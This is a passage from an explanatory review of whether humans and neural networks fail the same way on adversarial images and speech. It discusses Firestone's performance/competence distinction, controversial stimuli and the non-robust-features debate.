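The networks were initially poor at predicting which of these images people would disagree about. For one network, VGG, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. All the images were meant to be ambiguous, which may have made it harder for the network to tell them apart. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

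Wei and colleagues then trained networks on the answers of 18 individuals and used the networks to generate new digits meant to make one person in a pair see, for example, a 3 and the other a 7. When the two people did split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than on the earlier images. Some of the disagreement must therefore reflect stable differences between people, since a network could not learn to predict random slips.

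Borji studied the reverse case, in which a network still correctly labels a picture that people can no longer recognise. He altered small photographs so heavily that some looked like coloured noise, while ensuring that the attacked network still classified them all correctly. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only about 49% of the most heavily altered pictures. A pilot with five people also suggested that people do worse than the attacked network, but it was too small to establish how much worse.

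## When a human error and a machine error count as the same failure

Adversarial images can push people and networks towards the same wrong label, but researchers who accept that result still disagree about whether the two errors count as the same failure. They disagree partly about vision and partly about what "same" means.

### Five possible claims

Suppose an image of a cat is altered, and both a network and a person who sees it for about 70 milliseconds call it a dog. The claim that they failed in the same way could mean any of five things.

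| Claim | What would decide it |
|---|---|
| The same images fool both | Whether the altered pictures that mislead most networks also mislead most people |
| Both err towards the same wrong class | Whether aiming the perturbation at another label moves people's answers in the same direction as the networks' |
| The perturbation affects both by a similar amount | Whether equally strong perturbations shift the evidence equally, in units of each observer's noise |
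| Both respond to the same features of the image | Whether removing one feature from the perturbation, such as a hint of a muzzle, stops the error in both |
| More time or freer answers help both alike | Whether longer viewing, extra processing steps or free naming reduces the errors of both |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A person and a network might both misclassify a photograph of a half-hidden cat, with the person calling it a rabbit and the network calling it a bottle. In the 2018 experiment, people pressed "dog" more often for an aeroplane when it had been perturbed to make networks classify it as a dog, so they erred in the same direction as the networks. But the causes could still differ, for example if the perturbation added a muzzle that people noticed and a fur-like texture that affected the networks more.

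An engineer who wants a person to check a machine's decisions needs to know whether the same images fool both, and how strongly. A person who errs on different images can still catch most of the machine's mistakes, regardless of which features each uses. A psychologist who wants to use networks as models of human vision needs them to rely on the same features as people, because a person and a network can give the same wrong answer while using different features.

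### Performance and competence

Two systems may know the same things even when their behaviour clearly differs. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Native English speakers know the grammar of their language, but they sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" through a slip of the tongue, and they get lost in long sentences with nested clauses because their memory is limited.

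Psychologists use this distinction to compare adults with infants and animals. Infants drop their toys without seeming to worry that they will fall, which could mean that infants know nothing about gravity or just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore had infants watch puppet shows, which they could do without using their hands. The infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Their toy-dropping therefore reflected a limit on performance rather than a lack of knowledge about gravity.

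The same method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they can't make the sounds. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar that lets signers build complex sentences. Since he didn't have to speak, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

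By this standard, a person who calls a cat a dog after 63 ms has failed in performance, since they can recognise the cat when given more time. The network's error is harder to classify, because the network may have learned the wrong thing about dogs, or something about the test may keep it from showing what it has learned.

### Making the comparison fair

Firestone proposes three rules for telling these possibilities apart: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, and adapt the task to each when testing both under the same conditions would be unfair.

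Machines often receive detail that people don't, because a network receives a picture's exact pixel values while a person sees the picture through a screen and an eye. An ordinary screen can't display a perturbation as small as the one in the textbook panda picture, so a person who still sees a panda hasn't resisted the perturbation.

The 2018 experiment is Firestone's main example of giving machines a human limit, because the attack had to work on networks that received each picture through a simulated retina. He concludes that this superficial limit reduced a difference that others had attributed to deeper processing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Elsayed and colleagues did not test people on perturbations made without the retina. Veerabadran and colleagues later could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. The 2018 perturbations were also far larger than the one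 added to the panda image and were aimed at ten networks at once, and either difference could explain why people responded to them.

Researchers can also impose a machine's limits on people, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a network's labels. Firestone adds that comparing single answers can exaggerate a disagreement. One person looking at Michelangelo's *David* may say "man" and another "marble", although each would have given the other's answer second. Asking people for a ranked list would show whether the network's label was among their next choices.

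He mentions brief exposure as another machine-like limit, since it should favour fast, feedforward vision over slower thought. But people who see a picture for 63 ms probably still have time for some feedback, which makes them less limited than the network in that respect, and they miss detail that the network keeps.

A comparison can be unfair even when people and networks see the same images. In one experiment that Firestone describes, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapsed when the piece became slightly smaller. Networks shown the same pieces got worse only gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects by a different kind of process. But the researchers had found those pieces by testing people, and when another team found pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

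Adversarial experiments have the same imbalance, and it favours people, because researchers build the perturbations against networks. This partly explains why the perturbations affect networks much more than people. Perturbations made with the networks that Gaziv and colleagues attacked disrupted human answers much more than equally strong ones made with an ordinary network, so those networks may be a closer substitute for human vision.

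Firestone also gives an example of a difference that remains under fair testing. Nine convolutional networks learned to detect whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance at detecting whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Poor eyesight can't explain why people did better, and people and networks had the same two labels. These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result applies to a particular kind of network, not to machines in general.

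### Tests that reveal partial knowledge

People often pick up more than they can report. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested this with adversarial speech, spoken commands distorted so that a speech-recognition program can decode them but people supposedly hear only noise. In earlier research, nobody who heard the clips could write down the commands. Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people for each of five experiments, kept the about 77% who passed attention and sound checks, and asked them easier questions.

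| Task | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Hear a clip played forwards and backwards, and pick the one containing speech | 70.6% |
| Hear one clip and say whether it contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, hearing the clip once and seeing the options afterwards | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Signal detection theory explains most of the drop from 70.6% when people chose between two clips to 62.2% when they labelled one, without any loss of sensitivity. The formula for an unbiased choice between two clips gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.77, and the formula for labelling one clip gives 0.62. A repeat of the first experiment gave 63.8%, or a d′ of only 0.50, so there is no clear sign that people heard less in single clips.

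The sums are the hardest to solve from a fragment. Someone who hears only "minus" can still guess that the smaller answer is more likely, but people were right 67.8% of the time even when that strategy would have given the wrong answer. Still, if people either understood a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% means that they understood only about 29% of the sums.

Such tests can therefore refute the claim that people perceive nothing in a signal that a machine recognises. They are much weaker evidence about whether people perceive it as well as the machine, or in the same way. Zhou and Firestone are careful to conclude about images that people and machines share features that they prioritise "or can prioritize". People who find a crossword puzzle in a striped pattern when asked to choose a label may never use those stripes in normal vision.

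Lepori and Firestone also suggest using restrictive tests to make people fail like machines. Networks often classify a picture by its texture, while people go by shape, but people might use texture too if they had to answer quickly after a glimpse. With rotated objects, however, a shorter exposure did not clearly make people's errors more like those of networks, so there is little reason to expect this to work.

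### Who decides what counts as a mistake

All these comparisons assume that calling an altered picture of a cat a dog is a mistake. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but the true class of an altered photograph is harder to establish because, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, the picture probably no longer matches any real scene. They use the label of the unaltered picture as the correct answer, which works only if the perturbation hasn't changed the true class. As evidence that it hasn't, they note that people with no time limit generally still see the original animal, and they invite readers to check this on the pictures in the paper.

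But this answer defines what a picture shows by what people say when they have enough time to look. If most people called an altered cat a dog after a long look, the researchers could no longer say that the perturbation had fooled them, because by the researchers' own standard it would have turned the picture into a dog. So people with enough time resist adversarial images partly by definition. Elsayed and colleagues recognise this problem and say that anyone who wants to fool people who have no time limit will need a better standard than human labels.

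One alternative is to label a picture by what it originally showed, so that a photograph of a cat remains a photograph of a cat however much someone alters it. Under this rule, the people who chose the target label in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues made real errors. But Borji altered photographs until they looked like coloured noise, and a network could still recognise them. The rule would count the network as right and people who can't recognise the photographs as wrong, even though, by human judgement, the objects are no longer there.

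Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid having to choose a standard. They point out that a large perturbation can turn a picture into a valid example of another class, in which case the attack hasn't succeeded. They therefore look for pictures on which two networks disagree. In its simplest form, the score they try to raise is

score = min[ P_A(a), P_B(b) ]

where P_A(a) is the probability that network A gives label a, and P_B(b) is the probability that network B gives a different label b. If A is 90% sure that a picture shows a 7 and B is 80% sure that it shows a 3, the score is 0.8. If both are sure that it shows a 7, the score is close to zero. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts the pixels to raise the score, and people then judge the result.

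When networks classify a picture differently, at least one of them must be wrong. People's answers must also disagree with at least one network, so each picture helps show which network behaves more like people. This method tests whether people and networks give the same answers, rather than whether they make the same mistakes, so researchers don't need to know what an altered picture really shows.

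### The longer look

The main objection to calling the failures the same is that the mask interrupted the person, who usually corrects the error with a longer look. The network has already processed the whole picture and given its final answer.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a single-pass network cannot take a longer look. If a person's first pass and the network's only pass lead to the same wrong answer, the two may fail alike up to that point, and people would differ only in having a later stage that catches the error. This reply keeps the comparison but narrows it from the whole person to an early stage of human vision. It also needs evidence that a 63 ms exposure isolates that stage, which the evidence on feedback makes doubtful.

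The objection also has a weakness, because a longer look may correct the answer without removing the perturbation's influence. A person who sees that a picture shows a cat may still find it slightly more dog-like than the unperturbed version. With no time limit, people still made more errors on perturbed cats and dogs than on the controls, and Gaziv and colleagues found little improvement between 100 and 800 ms.

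More time also affects people and networks differently. A person can move their eyes to a muzzle that was blurred at first and gain new evidence. An ordinary network given the same picture again repeats the same calculation and gives the same answer. Extra processing steps would help only if they corrected the first interpretation or returned to the picture for something the network had missed.

Elsayed and colleagues suspect that feedback connections help people resist the perturbations, and they suggest that security researchers study such connections. They acknowledge that people might be just as vulnerable to an attack designed for a system with feedback. Adding recurrence to networks has not clearly made their errors more like people's, as the results for CORnet-S showed.

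Golan and colleagues tested this more directly with nine models for recognising handwritten digits, two of them recurrent. When they created pictures to make either recurrent model disagree with another network trained only to assign labels, the pictures had somewhat more structure than usual, but people still mostly couldn't recognise a digit in them.

Models that compared the picture with an expectation did better. One kind learns what each digit usually looks like, then works out which digit best accounts for the picture. When the researchers made images that such a model classified differently from a model that only assigned labels, people could almost always recognise a digit in them, and it matched the first model's answer. A capsule network, one of the recurrent networks, also improved when its answer depended on how well it could reconstruct the picture.

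This resembles the comparison step in Zhaoping's account of feedback. Checking an interpretation against the image may therefore matter more than having extra time. The evidence comes from small models built by 2020 and tested mostly on digits, and none of the models fully explained the human answers. Still, it suggests examining whether a newer system that works through several steps before answering checks its first reading against the image, because steps that only elaborate on a mistaken reading won't correct it.

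### Patterns that work but that people barely use

A small perturbation may fool a network because the network relies on patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these patterns are real clues to what a photograph shows. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so a tail is no more useful to it than a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

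They define a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, the label y is +1 for a dog, say, and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero

where E means the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

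E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than zero

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, so its usefulness is 0.3. If an attacker can shift it by 0.1 in any picture, its usefulness is still 0.2 in the worst case, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the worst case is −0.2. The feature then indicates the wrong animal, so it is useful but non-robust.

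To test whether networks can learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed small photographs from ten classes so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of new, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

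That version assigned the wrong classes at random. In a stricter version, every picture from one class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The new network therefore saw dog features paired with the wrong label during training, yet it still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. The perturbations came from a network trained on correct labels, so the new network may partly have copied what the first had learned. But the useful information must have reached it mainly through the perturbations, since the visible features were paired with wrong labels.

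Ilyas and colleagues also use this idea to explain why attacks transfer. They trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the kinds that learned most from those pictures, as expected if perturbations transfer between networks that rely on similar features.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network's error differs in an important way from that of a person who had too little time. The network has correctly detected a clue that normally indicates a dog, which an attacker has added to a picture of a cat. The person may not have seen enough of any clue. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. But people's choices between two altered omelettes followed the perturbation slightly more often than chance even at ε = 2, so people must be able to detect something in perturbations this small.

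*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a hypothesis that could explain both observations. Many non-robust features may respond to small parts of an object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that people also use to recognize it. Networks and people would then use the same feature to very different degrees, so a slight change to the whiskers might decide a network's answer but barely influence a person's.

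Other researchers doubt that non-robust features should be called real. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use such features at all. It calls these images "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots specific to one trained network. People are unlikely to share a blind spot that other networks lack. The 2018 attack probably relied little on such blind spots, because its perturbations had to fool many networks and also fooled others.

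Some non-robust features could instead be artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the way a system processes its input. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The drop reliably indicates that the train is moving, but it would mislead anyone who took it for a change in the horn itself. A network's artefacts might likewise predict the right label in ordinary photographs without corresponding to anything in the animal. Human vision seems to have artefacts too, such as the false tilt people see in black-and-white dots.

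People respond to perturbations made with both convolutional networks and transformers. This is evidence that artefacts of one network design don't fully explain the effect, because perturbations that exploited only those artefacts should have little influence on systems built differently.

### Agreement that could have failed

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) challenge the broader view that neural networks are the best models of biological vision. They note that supporters of this view rely largely on a few kinds of success, including how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict which objects people will misclassify. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains the principle behind this line of criticism, which is that data that agree with a claim support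 it only if the test could have shown the claim to be false.

Golan and colleagues give an example of how agreement between a network and people can easily mislead. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by the traces the cameras leave in the images, and it would agree with people on almost every ordinary photograph. A less accurate network that relied on the animals' appearance would be closer to human vision, but the camera-based network would still score higher on more photographs of the same kind.

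By this standard, the aeroplane trials of 2018 were a fair test of whether people and networks err in the same direction, because people could easily have pressed each button equally often whatever the target, but did not. The trials didn't test whether people and networks use the same features, since several different features could have produced the same result. Dujmović and colleagues tested the fooling images more strictly by offering more plausible alternative labels, and much of the earlier agreement between people and networks disappeared.

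A similarly demanding test of whether people and networks use the same features would start with a specific guess, such as that both respond to a faint muzzle. Researchers could remove the muzzle from some perturbations and an equally visible patch from others, and predict that only removing the muzzle would stop both people and networks from answering "dog".
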